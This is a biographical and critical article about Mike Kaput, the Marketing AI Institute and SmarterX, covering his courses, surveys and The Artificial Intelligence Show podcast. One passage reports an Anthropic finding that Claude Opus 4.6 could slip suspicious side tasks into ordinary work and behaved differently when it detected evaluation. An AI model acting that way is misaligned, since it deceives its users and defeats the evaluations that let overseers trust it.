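# Mike Kaput: career, teaching and commentary on artificial intelligence

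## How did Mike Kaput come to work on AI for business?

Mike Kaput is an American writer and marketer who explains artificial intelligence to people in business. He is chief content officer of Marketing AI Institute, a company in Cleveland, Ohio, that sells courses and runs a conference on AI. People outside marketing are most likely to know him from The Artificial Intelligence Show, the weekly news podcast he hosts with Paul Roetzer, or from *Marketing Artificial Intelligence*, the book the two published in 2022.

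Roetzer founded three companies that figure in Kaput's career: PR 20/20, Marketing AI Institute and, later, SmarterX. Kaput worked as a consultant at PR 20/20, a Cleveland marketing agency that created Marketing AI Institute in 2016 to teach marketers about AI. According to Smart Business Dealmakers' *PR 20/20 acquired by Blue Cypress*, the institute became a separate company under Roetzer's ownership in 2019, and he kept it when he sold the agency in August 2021. SmarterX's *Meet Our Hosts* lists SmarterX as the institute's parent brand and Roetzer as founder and chief executive of both.

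Nearly all public information about Kaput's life before he worked on AI comes from him, his employers, or podcast hosts introducing him. The accounts agree on the order of events but give few dates.

### Political science, Arabic and Cairo

Sources on Kaput's education are sparse. MarketMuse's *Marketing AI Profile*, from about 2019, lists his subjects at Denison University, a liberal arts college in Ohio, as political science, Arabic and English literature, but gives no degree or year. Kaput mentions studying political science in Earley Information Science's *Using AI to Enhance Marketing Operations with Mike Kaput* (2021), a podcast interview that gives the fullest account of these years. He planned to work in government at the time. He studied abroad in Cairo and later moved back there because learning more Arabic "seemed like a good idea" for that career. He says he moved back in the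 depths of "the economic crisis", presumably the one that began in 2008.

Kaput dropped the government plan in Cairo. He fell into reporting and editing for a couple of magazines, loved it, and stayed in that work for a few years. The show notes to Connect The Dots' *Storytelling Around Technology* (2025), another podcast interview, add that the magazines were in English, but neither account names them. Since Kaput was working in Cleveland by April 2014 and freelanced in between, the Cairo years must fall within the five years after the crash.

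Back in the United States, Kaput took freelance writing jobs and did some marketing consulting. Kaput left journalism partly because of conditions in the field. Kaput told Earley Information Science that friends and colleagues were losing their jobs or were overworked and underpaid, and recalled wondering whether the same skills might be useful elsewhere. Marketing agencies were hiring people who could write.

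### The agency years

PR 20/20 was an unusual agency by its founder's account. The agency, now called Ready North, says on its web page *Paul Roetzer* that Roetzer decided in February 2004, while working at a traditional public relations firm, that the agency business was broken. He thought billing by the hour made staff worry more about their quota of hours than about results, and that the usual measures of success, such as press clippings, had no real connection to whether a client sold anything. Roetzer opened PR 20/20 in November 2005. Ohio University, where he studied journalism, gives the founding year as 2004, which seems to be when he had the idea.

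In 2007 the agency became the first partner of HubSpot, a company whose software automates many routine marketing tasks, such as sending emails and tracking who responds. That partnership shaped the work Kaput learned there, known as inbound marketing, in which a business attracts customers with material they are already looking for. Content marketing is the part of inbound marketing that involves publishing this material as articles, guides and videos.

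The date PR 20/20 hired Kaput is unclear. The earliest dated evidence is *Mike Kaput*, his author page at the Content Marketing Institute, a trade publisher. Its byline calls him an "inbound marketing consultant at PR 20/20", and the one article listed dates from 21 April 2014. The article was about Medium, a publishing site started by Evan Williams and Biz Stone, two of Twitter's founders. Kaput compared changes in reading habits to changes in grocery shopping. People once went from shop to shop but now expect to find everything in one place, and he argued that readers with far too much to read would come to want the same.

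Ready North's *What Medium Says About the Future of Content Marketing*, published on the agency's own blog, covers the theme at greater length. The post has no byline, but its portrait has the initials MK in the file name, so Kaput probably wrote it. It first explains how Medium worked. Writers typed stories straight into Medium's editor and put them in one or more themed collections, which did not sort by date as a blog does. Readers followed collections and clicked a button to recommend stories they liked. Those recommendations, along with Medium's algorithms and human editors, helped determine how visible a story was. Writers could see how many people had opened a story and Medium's estimate of how many had read it. The post cautions that nobody outside Medium could tell how accurate that estimate was, because the company kept the algorithm to itself.

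The broader argument was that once everyone could publish, readers had more than they could handle, and the big platforms began choosing for them. Changes to Facebook's news feed had already sharply cut the number of people who saw companies' posts. A business that used such platforms to send readers to its own website might soon find that the readers never left the platform, and that "someone else owns the megaphone". So companies should find employees who could write well under their own names, since the platforms were starting to favour individuals over brands. They should also try new platforms early, because failing on one did far less harm than missing it, and tell stories instead of selling.

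Some of that is ordinary agency advice, and a firm that sells writing has an interest in recommending more of it. The explanation of the mechanism is better, and the caution about the reading figures is the kind a reporter would include. A few years later, Kaput made the point about the risk of waiting again, this time about AI instead of Medium. In the MarketMuse profile, he predicts that AI will produce "big winners and big losers in the economy".

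Besides Medium, Kaput also tried to explain Bitcoin to beginners in the years before AI took over his work. *Bitcoin in Plain English* is a short guide that, according to its subtitle, covers what Bitcoin is, why it matters and how to buy it. The institute's staff page, Marketing AI Institute's *Mike Kaput*, describes it as a beginner's guide. It was out by the time of the MarketMuse profile, which lists no other book, but neither page gives a year of publication. Kaput used nearly the same order for AI in a reading list for marketers that MarketMuse links to. The list starts with what AI is and why it matters, clears up some misconceptions, and finishes with how to begin using it.

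### How an agency's interest in software became a company

Roetzer became interested in AI first. Ohio University traces his interest to the 2011 quiz match in which Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Roetzer was then finishing a book on how to run a marketing agency. He began reading about AI and came to think that it would disrupt the marketing business far more than his own reforms had. Kaput told the university that Roetzer stood out for his "relentless curiosity about what comes next". Kaput joined him in around 2015, according to MarketMuse, which fits Kaput's remark in the autumn of 2021 that the two had begun talking seriously about AI about six years earlier. Neither knew much at the start, and Kaput recalls having read a couple of articles and maybe a book or two.

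A story about the Associated Press caught their attention. The news agency had started using software to write its reports on company earnings. PR 20/20 had been hiring former journalists to write for its clients, but articles took a long time to produce and, as Kaput admitted to Earley Information Science, did not always work. Software that could write even formulaic news stories was directly relevant to the work PR 20/20 was paying those writers to do.

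The second attraction, which mattered more for Kaput's career, was that few people were connecting AI to business results, while software companies were using vague buzzwords to sell it to marketers. Kaput and Roetzer started writing about it, and in 2016 the agency created the institute, which was at first mainly a place to publish that writing. Three years later, MarketMuse still called it a "content hub". By then Kaput had written more than 150 articles for it, about one a week. For one of them he interviewed six specialists about what AI could not do for marketers, which was useful because most of the available information came from vendors.

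The writing found a large audience, and the institute could now apply the method PR 20/20 had used for its clients for years. Free articles bring in readers, often through search engines. Some of those readers leave an email address, and a few eventually buy something. The institute had nothing to sell until it launched MAICON, the Marketing AI Conference, in 2019 and an online school, AI Academy for Marketers, in 2020. The business outgrew the agency model because a recorded course can go to any number of people, while an agency works client by client.

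Kaput and his colleagues were also trying the tools themselves, with mixed results. He told Earley that they had "swung and missed on a couple of pilots", losing time and money, and had learned that a business should write down how it works before adding AI.

The institute raised outside money after splitting from the agency. In May 2021, Marketing AI Institute (2021) announced a $1 million seed round, the first sizeable investment a young company takes. The round was led by Blue Cypress, a family of companies founded by the technology entrepreneur Amith Nagarajan. Kaput dates the money to late 2020 and describes the decision as "a big bet" that marketers were finally ready, made after watching the pandemic and the direction of the industry. In August 2021, Blue Cypress bought all of PR 20/20, but not the institute. Roetzer stayed on to run the agency at first, and it changed its name to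 Ready North in 2022.

The press release also lists the institute's corporate sponsors, including HubSpot, Drift, Persado and MarketMuse. All four sell software to marketers, so the institute was taking money from makers of AI tools while teaching marketers how to choose them. This is common enough in trade education, and Kaput was open about having favourite tools, but it means the warm MarketMuse profile did not come from a disinterested party.

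### From director to chief content officer

In the profile, Kaput is director of the institute, responsible for building its audience, arranging partnerships and promoting its products and services. As part of the job, he was also scheduled to speak at the first MAICON about how marketers could protect their careers as AI spread. The talk was to draw on his own moves from journalist to marketer and then to what the programme called an "AI-powered marketing technologist".

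He still worked at the agency. An undated byline in Brandknew, a marketing magazine, lists him as both director of the institute and senior consultant at PR 20/20. Podcast episode notes from August 2020, collected on Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of mike kaput*, list the same two jobs and a third as an instructor at AI Academy. The Marketing AI Institute's longer biography, *About Mike Kaput*, describes his job at HubSpot's first partner agency as "a marketing leadership role". That is a grander description than consultant or senior consultant, the agency titles in bylines and show notes from the time. It may still be accurate, since PR 20/20 had a staff of only 16 when Ohio University wrote about it, and a senior consultant at a firm that size may well have had significant leadership duties.

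There seems to be no public announcement of Kaput's promotion to chief content officer. The notes to an episode of the institute's podcast still list Kaput as director on 9 February 2021. A listing of 5 September 2021 uses "CCO", though it attaches the title to the conference, and Earley Information Science used the full title on 1 October. The change therefore most likely came between February and early September. In those months the institute also announced its funding and hired a chief growth officer, and its parent agency was sold. The new title may have been part of the same reorganisation, but there is no source for this.

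Kaput's separation from the agency was less clear-cut than it appears on paper. In the Earley interview, which took place after that September's conference and therefore after the sale, Kaput says PR 20/20 is "still where I work today". Job titles in podcast listings may also be unreliable. A February 2023 listing has Kaput as "Director of Marketing" at the institute but gets the institute's name wrong.

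Kaput's work changed less than his title. In 2021 he described a typical day as making content, promoting it, or working out how to make it perform better, to turn website visitors into paying members or conference guests. Two years later, in the Leveraging AI podcast episode *Can you turn your marketing strategy from meh to magnificent using AI?*, his job was still officially "growing our audience", with a dozen or two other tasks added. The company then had about seven people, two of whom had started that day. The podcast's host counted Kaput among the institute's founding team, which is fair, since he had been writing for it since about 2016, although Roetzer founded it.

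The SmarterX name was on the company's website by December 2024. According to June 2025 notes on Ivy.fm, the institute began by teaching marketers, and SmarterX now extends that teaching to sales, human resources and legal departments. The notes list Kaput as chief content officer of the institute and a "strategic leader" at SmarterX.

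## What does Kaput write and teach as chief content officer?

Kaput's articles, courses, talks and research reports serve the same purpose as the content he once produced for the agency's clients. According to his biography in *An Essential Blueprint to Understanding and Applying AI in Marketing*, a Marketing AI Institute page promoting his 2022 book, he uses content marketing "to grow and scale traffic, leads, and revenue", where leads are possible customers. He tends to reuse material, turning podcast discussions into articles and survey results into lessons.

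### A book published five months before ChatGPT

In *Marketing Artificial Intelligence*, Roetzer and Kaput (2022) told marketers that they could get a lot out of AI without a huge project. They wrote that a few well-chosen uses would save time and improve results, and that the future was "marketer plus machine". The 256-page book came out on 28 June 2022. Its opening chapters explain what AI is and how to get started. The next ten each cover one area of marketing, from advertising to social media, and the last three cover spreading AI through a company and what it means for people.

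Michael Diamond (2023), who teaches marketing at New York University, reviewed the book and singled out two of its tools. The Marketer-to-Machine Scale sorts software into five levels of automation, so buyers can judge how much a product would change the work. The 5Ps (planning, production, personalization, promotion and performance) sort AI products by purpose. Diamond liked the book and found it practical and well researched. His main reservation was that a customer's relationship with a brand is partly emotional, and using AI there could put a company's reputation at risk. He said both tools could be tested in individual cases but reported no tests.

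Some of this aged quickly. The institute's page for the book says that AI marketing software "may never achieve the sci-fi vision of self-running, self-improving autonomous systems". SmarterX lists a post by Kaput from 7 January 2026 about OpenAI's search for someone to manage the risks of self-improving AI. By that November, SmarterX's blog was covering evidence that AI had sped up research at Anthropic, and SmarterX was testing agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

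The book's guidance on vendors has probably dated as well. It recommended companies to watch in each area of marketing, which made sense when a marketer bought one product to write emails and another to place advertisements. ChatGPT and its rivals can do much of both. Kaput's 2025 marketing course has learners look first at software they already own, then at the general models, and last at specialist products.

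The advice on where to begin has lasted much better. A companion workbook had readers rate each possible use of AI by how valuable it would be to automate and how able they were to automate it. Kaput still teaches those two ratings, which don't depend on any particular product and so still applied after ChatGPT arrived.

### Choosing a first use for AI

In SmarterX's *AI for Marketing Course Series* (2025), Kaput teaches learners to think of a job as a "bundle of tasks" and to enter each one in a workbook. For example, an agency marketer who produces a monthly client report would list collecting the figures, making charts, writing a commentary and talking the client through it as separate tasks. Learners can also use JobsGPT, a SmarterX chatbot, to find tasks they have left out.

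The next step is to check which tasks suit AI. SmarterX's *Turn AI understanding into action with Piloting AI* (2025) gives four signs to look for: the task is data-driven, repetitive, predictive or generative (it produces something such as text or images). Collecting figures is data-driven and repetitive, and writing the commentary is generative. The conversation with the client doesn't obviously show any of the four signs.

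The marketer then rates the remaining tasks by value and ability. Automating the figures might save a day a month, and the agency may already own software that can do it, so that task goes to the top of the list. Automating the commentary might save less time, because someone would have to check it carefully. Once the marketer has found a tool, the agency runs a small pilot and evaluates it before going further. Reporting was also an early subject of Kaput's own articles. *How AI Tools Dropped One Agency's Reporting Time by 97%*, which he wrote for HubSpot's blog in about 2020, is a guide to it.

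The method is easy to follow and makes a vague worry about AI manageable. But both ratings are guesses by the person doing the exercise, and the ability rating goes out of date whenever a better model appears. Listing existing tasks is also unlikely to reveal more than faster ways of doing them, so the marketer in the example could automate the whole report without asking whether the client reads it.

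The Piloting AI series addresses that last weakness with a second method, which starts from a business problem. The agency might note that clients leave after a year, write down what that costs, and then look for ways AI could help. Learners sort the possible solutions into quick wins, "sweetspots" and moonshots before making a plan. SmarterX recommends using both methods, which seems right, because the task list gets people started and the business problem gives them a reason to choose one project over another.

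### Kaput's share of the courses

Kaput and Roetzer taught the first edition of this series, Piloting AI for Marketers, in 2023. Marketing AI Institute advertised 17 short courses totaling more than seven hours, with a final exam and a certificate. The February 2024 update had 18 courses for beginners at every level, "from interns to CMOs", and added an introduction to generative AI. The institute announced it alongside Scaling AI, a ten-course series for business leaders that Roetzer taught.

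By August 2025, Roetzer and Kaput had divided the work more clearly. Roetzer is the only instructor named for the new edition of Piloting AI, which is now for business in general. Kaput is the only instructor named for AI for Marketing, a five-course series released the same month. The series covers the state of the profession, the task method, choosing tools and the basics of generative AI. Learners also build an AI assistant to advise them on their work.

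AI Academy has since grown well beyond marketing. By November 2026, SmarterX's *Start Your AI Transformation* listed series for eight industries and eight business departments, including insurance, manufacturing, law and human resources. SmarterX's *Meet Your AI Academy Instructors* credits Kaput and Roetzer with the academy's course content but doesn't divide it between them, so it is hard to tell how much of the newer material is Kaput's. He does demonstrate tools in a series called AI Apps & Agents and host live classes with Roetzer. Members get all of this for $999 a year, according to SmarterX's *Accelerate AI Mastery. Empower Your Workforce*, while companies buying at least five licences pay $299 to $399 a person.

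### Talks and MAICON

The programme for Kaput's 2019 MAICON talk on marketing careers, as reproduced by MarketMuse, predicted that AI would make some marketing roles obsolete, change others and create new ones, and that marketers who prepared would have large opportunities.

By 2026, MAICON was addressing difficult questions about jobs, AI companies and harm to people as well as how to adopt AI, according to SmarterX. That year's main speakers included the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the journalists Kevin Roose and Karen Hao, and SmarterX put attendance in the thousands.

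Marketing AI Institute also lists talks or workshops by Kaput at ContentTech, the digitalNow Conference and Rutgers Business School. SmarterX says in his official biography that companies including the Financial Times, Vimeo and Vodafone left his talks ready to build "a competitive advantage with AI", but it gives no dates or topics.

### From guides to tools to articles about jobs

Kaput's early articles were mostly practical. Besides the reporting guide, he wrote for HubSpot about nine AI tools for social media and about adopting AI cheaply in three steps. His 2026 posts for SmarterX are closer to news analysis. In many of them, Kaput summarises someone's claim about AI and then gives Roetzer's response from the podcast.

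In *The Argument for AI as Jobs Creator, Not Destroyer*, published by SmarterX on 8 January 2026, Kaput begins with an argument by Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, that draws on the economist William Stanley Jevons. Jevons held that more efficient steam engines would increase the demand for coal, because cheaper power would lead people to build more engines. Levie expects cheap AI to have the same effect on knowledge work. He predicts that small firms will be able to afford research, contracts and campaigns that only large ones could buy before, and that the extra demand will create jobs.

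Roetzer has two main objections. People have limited attention, so they may not want endless marketing campaigns, however cheap. And earlier technologies spread over decades, whereas AI may put people out of work long before new kinds of job appear. He also says he can't work out what entry-level roles his own company should have. Kaput explains Levie's case fairly before turning to the objections, but he interviews only Roetzer, who is his boss, and doesn't give Levie a chance to respond.

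Kaput covers policy in much the same way. In another SmarterX post from that January day, he asked Roetzer about a proposal by Sal Khan, head of Khan Academy, that companies benefiting from AI should spend 1% of their profits on retraining workers. In June he wrote about policy writer Dean Ball's argument that the US government's voluntary tests of advanced models had in practice become a form of approval. Ball would rather regulate the companies than each model.

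The weakest of these pieces, SmarterX's *AI Won't Kill Jobs, Tech's Loudest Voices Say. New Data Disagrees* (19 May 2026), relies on the company's own survey, in which 71% of professionals expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within three years. Kaput contrasts this result with the views of several optimists, but a survey of expectations can't show that the optimists are wrong about employment. One of them had cited a count of US technology jobs, which had stayed level for three years.

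The article also reports that this pessimism rose from 53% to 71% in a year. The 53% comes from Marketing AI Institute's *2025 State of Marketing AI Report* (2025), which asked marketers about marketing jobs. SmarterX got the 71% by asking people in every business function about jobs in general. The new figure was 70% among marketers alone, so the change of audience hardly matters. Pessimism probably did rise, but it is harder to say by how much because the change of question might have affected the result.

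### The annual survey

The survey began in 2021 as a study of marketers and widened to all of business in its sixth edition. SmarterX's *2026 State of AI for Business Report* draws on 2,109 people who answered at least some of the survey's 34 questions between February and April. About a third worked in marketing, 28% were chief executives, presidents or founders, and 82% lived in the United States. Roetzer wrote the opening letter. Taylor Radey, SmarterX's director of research, presented the results at a webinar, according to Marketing AI Institute's *74% of Professionals Call AI Critically Important, But Their Companies Lag Behind*. Kaput uses the survey in his writing and teaching, but his role in producing it is unclear.

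Its most striking result is that only 20% were somewhat or very concerned about AI's effect on their own job, though 71% expected jobs to disappear overall. Individuals also seemed well ahead of their employers in adopting AI. Some 53% had built it into their work or were rethinking their work around it, but only 25% said their organisation had got past learning and pilot projects. Just 13% worked somewhere with a plan for AI, a committee to oversee it, rules for using it and an ethics policy.

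SmarterX recruited respondents mainly through its own website, newsletter, podcast and webinars. Its *Everyone Says They're Adopting AI. We Want to Know What That Means* also offered them a chance to win a year's membership of AI Academy. The report acknowledges that these respondents may know and use AI more than most people, so its adoption figures are likely to be too high for business as a whole. The effect on the jobs question is less obvious, but regular listeners had heard Roetzer warn about job losses for at least a year, which may have made them more pessimistic than other professionals.

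SmarterX makes money when businesses decide they need to learn about AI, and its survey finds every year that lack of education and training is the top barrier to using AI. The finding may well be true, but most respondents already followed a company that sells training. The share naming this barrier fell from 62% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, perhaps partly because the 2026 survey limited respondents to three barriers. Over the same period, the share whose employers offered training rose from 32% to 46%. The 32% figure was still on AI Academy's sales page in November 2026.

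In the report, only 15% of respondents wanted more training in prompting, the skill of writing instructions for a chatbot, while 51% wanted to learn about agents. SmarterX concludes that a company still teaching introductory prompting is "serving the needs of 2024, not 2026". That is awkward for the academy, because Kaput's marketing series ends with a course that teaches a simple prompting method. His demonstrations of apps and agents are closer to what respondents wanted.

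### Does the teaching work?

More than 800 people registered for the 2023 edition of Piloting AI, and registrations for Roetzer's free introductory class, which began in November 2021, have passed 40,000. These figures show demand, but not how many people finished, what they learned or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

Three customers praise the membership on the academy's website. One, who runs a one-person business, writes that its value "goes far beyond the annual investment". SmarterX chose these comments, and most courses can find some satisfied customers. The company also offers an AI Value Calculator, which estimates how much time and money training might save. A buyer would need to compare that estimate with the actual savings later.

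The final exams could provide better evidence, but there seem to be no published pass rates and no tests of what learners knew before they started. There also seems to be no study comparing people who took the courses with similar people who didn't. SmarterX reports that, with AI's help, it had a draft ready for design one week after closing the 2026 survey, down from four weeks. That is encouraging about the tools in experienced hands, but the teachers did this work, so it doesn't show what learners gain from the courses.

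The closest thing to a comparison is in the survey, where 37% of respondents whose organisations offered AI training said adoption was accelerating, against 21% of the rest. The question covered any kind of training from any provider, and respondents were judging their own organisations. SmarterX cautions that correlation is not causation, since the companies most committed to AI are also the most likely to provide such support.

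## How does The Artificial Intelligence Show work, and what is Kaput's part in it?

The Artificial Intelligence Show began in January 2021 as The Marketing AI Show, a series of interviews that Roetzer hosted on his own.

An episode list for Roetzer and Kaput's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* dates the first three interviews to 19 January 2021. The guests were from Salesforce, Microsoft and MarketMuse. In the first interview, The Marketing AI Show's *Salesforce Leader Discusses the Post-AI Consumer*, Roetzer and his guest, Mathew Sweezey, discussed how to explain machine learning to marketers who only wanted better results from their software.

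The show has changed twice since then. According to Marketing AI Institute's *Welcome to The Artificial Intelligence Show!*, the news format began with episode 20, and the show took its present name after 82 episodes. The institute gives no dates there, but we can estimate them from the episode numbers. ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of paul roetzer* dates episode 150 to 29 May 2025. If the show came out weekly until then, episode 20 fell around the start of December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, and the name changed in about February 2024. If so, the podcast dropped "marketing" from its title well before the company widened its courses and its survey.

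It is unclear exactly when Kaput became a regular on The Artificial Intelligence Show. The most likely point is episode 20, when the show switched to news, because the institute names him as the other host and says the format hasn't changed since. He was certainly a regular by episode 100, which Roetzer opened by introducing him as the co-host who joined him each week.

Episode 200 came out on 3 March 2026, and paying members of AI Academy could watch the hosts record it the day before. Episode 250 followed on 10 November. Its subjects included voters' opposition to data centres and a report on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

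The download figures come from the company. SmarterX's *200 Episodes and Counting... And We're Recording This One Live* (2026) put downloads at nearly one million in 2025. Judging by the numbering, the show released about 60 episodes that year, so each averaged around 16,000 downloads, or fewer if some downloads were of older episodes. The company has since rewritten the description of its first trailer, The Artificial Intelligence Show (2021), to advertise "2M+ downloads and 200+ episodes". On Apple Podcasts, Roetzer and Kaput's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* had 4.8 stars out of five from 199 ratings in March 2026.

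Download counts don't measure how many people listen, since one loyal listener can account for dozens. Roetzer said in December 2025 that several listeners had posted Spotify summaries showing more than 3,000 minutes of the show that year, or about 40 full episodes.

### How the hosts put an episode together

In episode 184 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, from that December, Roetzer described the routine. He and Kaput collect 50 or more sources during the week. On Sunday night they choose three main topics and seven to ten shorter items, which they call rapid fire. They record on Monday morning, and their colleagues release the episode on Tuesday with a transcript and links to everything the hosts mention.

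The hosts of The Artificial Intelligence Show aim for an hour, but Roetzer says they always take an hour and a quarter. Episodes have since run longer. Episode 249, *Anthropic Files for IPO, The Self-Driving Company* (2026), ran for 91 minutes, and the five news episodes before it were each at least that long.

Roetzer and Kaput record the show in one take. "We don't stop, we don't edit," Roetzer told listeners in February 2026. Software writes the transcripts and nobody corrects them. In one, Kaput's name appears as "Mike, put" when Roetzer introduces him.

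The Monday recording of The Artificial Intelligence Show can move when Roetzer travels. He and Kaput recorded episode 182 on a Friday because Roetzer was about to go on holiday. Episode 197, *Something Big Is Happening, Claude Safety Risks, AI for Customer Success*, took more rearranging, and Roetzer began it by explaining why it "almost didn't happen".

By Monday 9 February 2026 the team had agreed to skip a week, though neither host liked the idea. Roetzer would be away from Friday to Monday, which ruled out both the hosts' normal recording day and their backup Friday, and he was leaving again on Tuesday.

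The day after that meeting, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, posted on X an essay of about 5,000 words called *Something Big Is Happening*. It argued that AI had already taken over the technical side of his job and would soon do the same to other work done on a screen. People began asking the hosts what they thought of it. On Wednesday morning Roetzer messaged Kaput to suggest recording on Thursday. Kaput agreed, although both had presentations to give from noon that day at the company's online summit for agencies, so they would have to get up at about five to prepare.

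Roetzer wanted to record early because he expected to lose some of his thoughts if he waited ten days. The episode still came out the following Tuesday, when the recording was five days old instead of the usual 18 hours or so. The hosts had to guess what would happen in between, and Roetzer assumed that Shumer would be giving television interviews.

### Who does what

Kaput usually speaks first on a story. He spent about three minutes introducing Shumer's essay, covering who wrote it, its view count (72 million, which he had updated that morning) and its argument. He then asked Roetzer how much of it was hype.

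Roetzer talked for nearly 14 minutes. He disclosed that he and Kaput had known Shumer for years, and said Shumer had at times oversold advances in AI. He read out long passages of the essay and agreed with most of them, but argued that organisations would change much more slowly than the essay predicted because people resist change. Kaput then spoke again for just under two minutes, mainly to agree and to recommend Shumer's advice about personal finances.

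The second topic was similar, with Kaput speaking for about two minutes and Roetzer for more than 15. They spoke for roughly equal time on most of the short items. Kaput also read an advertisement and closed the show with the next week's poll questions.

Kaput speaks much less than Roetzer but does most of the reporting, and his questions are sometimes sharper than the answers he gets. His summaries let listeners who have never heard of Shumer or Anthropic's safety reports follow what comes next.

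The second topic, for example, was a report Anthropic had published on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would secretly work against the people using it. The company judged the risk very low and thought the model had no dangerous goals of its own. But in tests the model was better than earlier ones at slipping suspicious side tasks into ordinary work, and it behaved differently when it detected that it was being evaluated. Kaput asked whether the lack of bad intentions mattered if the model did these things anyway, and how anyone could know the evaluations worked.

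Roetzer first answered that Anthropic had taken "an informal poll of 16 employees", but Anthropic had asked them whether the model, with better tools around it, could replace a junior researcher within three months. Roetzer read out the correct wording about ten minutes later, but anyone who had stopped listening by then could have believed that 16 people had voted on whether Claude was safe.

The same episode has smaller slips. Roetzer turned Kaput's 72 million views into "72 million people", although one person can view a post many times. Kaput said that half of the 12 co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI had left in the same week, but then named only three. Half may have been the total who had left since the company began. Mistakes like these are normal in live conversation, but the hosts record in one take and so can't fix them before release. Listeners can at least check the claims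 against the published links.

Roetzer also speaks at length with little challenge. Kaput works for him and doesn't openly disagree with him anywhere in the episode. The people they discuss aren't there to respond, and the institute turns away would-be guests on the grounds that the show is about news. This format suits a quick briefing but works less well for a dispute, where a safety researcher, for example, might have told the hosts that they had misread a report.

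### The weekly poll

Since the autumn of 2025, the hosts have also run AI Pulse, a weekly two-question poll on the company's website. They choose questions that fit the week's topics and read out the results in the next episode. In December 2025, Roetzer said that 100 to 150 people usually answered.

One question they reported on in episode 197 was whether a recent experience with AI had made people rethink the value of a skill they had built over their career. Of those who answered, 67% said yes, AI was already doing something they used to do. Another 27% said somewhat, because they could see it coming but it hadn't happened yet. Roetzer added the two to get 94% and asked listeners to keep that number in mind for the discussion of Shumer's essay.

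The 94% is misleading because it combines people who were still waiting for the change with people who had been through it. The 67% is more informative, but only about the people who answered. If 125 people had answered and the company had picked them at random from all workers, the figure for all workers would probably be within about eight points of 67%. But the respondents had chosen to follow a podcast about AI and to fill in a poll about it. Like the annual survey's respondents, they probably use AI more than most people, so they have had more chances to see it do something they used to do. People who have seen this happen may also be more likely to respond. Collecting more answers from the same audience wouldn't correct either bias.

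When 49% of AI Pulse respondents in December called their jobs extremely secure, Roetzer said he wouldn't expect such confidence from a broader group. In February he again called the poll informal and said it covered only the show's audience, but a minute later he referred to "94% of people". The poll is more useful for telling the hosts what their listeners think than for measuring wider opinion, and Roetzer says the results have sometimes surprised them.

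### The company's products on the show

The company advertises its own courses and events in most episodes. Episode 197 began with a plug for three free webinars, and Kaput later asked listeners to take the annual survey. For the 250th episode, SmarterX (2026) offered $250 off the first year of an AI Academy membership. It also promised a private, in-person session with Roetzer to any company that bought at least 250 licences.

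The third main topic of episode 197 was harder to separate from the news than an advertisement, which listeners can easily skip. For 17 minutes the hosts discussed a score that Roetzer had designed to predict which AI Academy customers would renew, buy more or leave. Roetzer had described the task to ChatGPT and Gemini, edited their suggestions into a draft, and then asked Claude for its own version without showing it the draft. Claude also produced a workbook with weights for each factor and instructions for building the score in the company's customer database. Roetzer estimated that he had done 50 to 100 hours of work in three to five hours.

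This was probably the most practical part of the episode. Roetzer read out his prompts and said his colleagues had found a faster way to use the score than any of the chatbots had. Kaput then turned one person's story into steps that people in other jobs could copy, as he does in his courses, starting with a clear statement of the problem. But listeners also heard at length what AI Academy offers and that more than 150 companies had signed up. Roetzer thought the score could be worth millions of dollars, though nobody had used it yet.

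### AI Answers and Kaput's interviews

On some Thursdays, The Artificial Intelligence Show releases an extra episode called AI Answers, which Roetzer normally hosts with Cathy McPhillips, now SmarterX's chief marketing officer. The series started with episode 150. In episode 156, Roetzer said that the questions came from people at the company's classes and online events, and that he planned two or three of these episodes a month. The actual pace was slower, and the fourteenth was episode 199, nine months after the launch. The questions are about listeners' own workplaces, such as who should be in charge of AI training or how to prevent burnout.

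Kaput took McPhillips's place for episode 246 in October 2026, which he and Roetzer recorded at MAICON, but he has otherwise had little to do with the series. He also doesn't host The Road to AGI, an occasional series that SmarterX's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* describes as Roetzer's look at the path to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

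By September 2026 Kaput had his own series, AI Transformations, in which he interviews executives about how their organisations have adopted AI. The podcast began with this kind of interview and has now returned to it, with Kaput, a former reporter, asking the questions. His guests that autumn came from the hospital group Baptist Health South Florida, the online marketplace Alibaba.com and the wedding retailer David's Bridal. The Baptist Health episode includes a section on what had been messier or harder than expected, which is useful to ask about when an executive is there to describe a success.

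Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models, sponsors AI Answers and some of Kaput's interviews. Its parent company also makes Gemini, which Roetzer and Kaput regularly compare with rival models on Tuesdays. The sponsor and the subject overlapped more closely in the David's Bridal episode, which Google Cloud paid for, because the retailer discussed a new platform for wedding suppliers that it had built on Google Cloud. The show notes disclose both the sponsorship and the platform's use of Google Cloud.

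## What has Kaput said about AI, work and risk?

Kaput has predicted since at least 2019 that AI would disrupt marketing careers. In early 2026 he began telling podcast listeners how it had affected his own career.

In 2019 Kaput expected AI to remove some marketing jobs, change others and create new ones. The abstract for his MAICON talk that year offered steps to help marketers "both survive and thrive". In the same MarketMuse profile, Kaput himself said that marketing was approaching "an inflection point" and that AI could make people's lives and businesses more successful. He gave no dates or numbers there and didn't name the jobs that AI would remove. His forecast is so general that it would be hard to get wrong, since the spread of computers through offices had much the same effect on jobs.

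His remedy was preparation. Kaput had already moved from journalism to marketing himself, so he had reason to trust in retraining.

### "My Move 37 Moment for Writing"

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind to play the board game Go, stunned expert players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Roetzer uses "Move 37 moment" to mean the point when people realise that AI is better than they are at what they do. Kaput had his at the end of 2025. He was writing a strategy for the company's content studio, which he finished around 1 January, and ended up opening it with a short essay called "My Move 37 Moment for Writing".

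SmarterX doesn't seem to have published the essay, but Kaput described it in episode 196 of The Artificial Intelligence Show, which he and Roetzer recorded on 9 February 2026. He said he had written professionally for a very long time, thought of writing as his superpower, and considered himself "just shy" of world class. But he now had to admit that AI was a better writer than he was "in every way that counts".

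Moments later he made the weaker claim that AI was just as good as he was at turning his ideas into good, logical and moving prose, was "way faster", and would probably be better soon.

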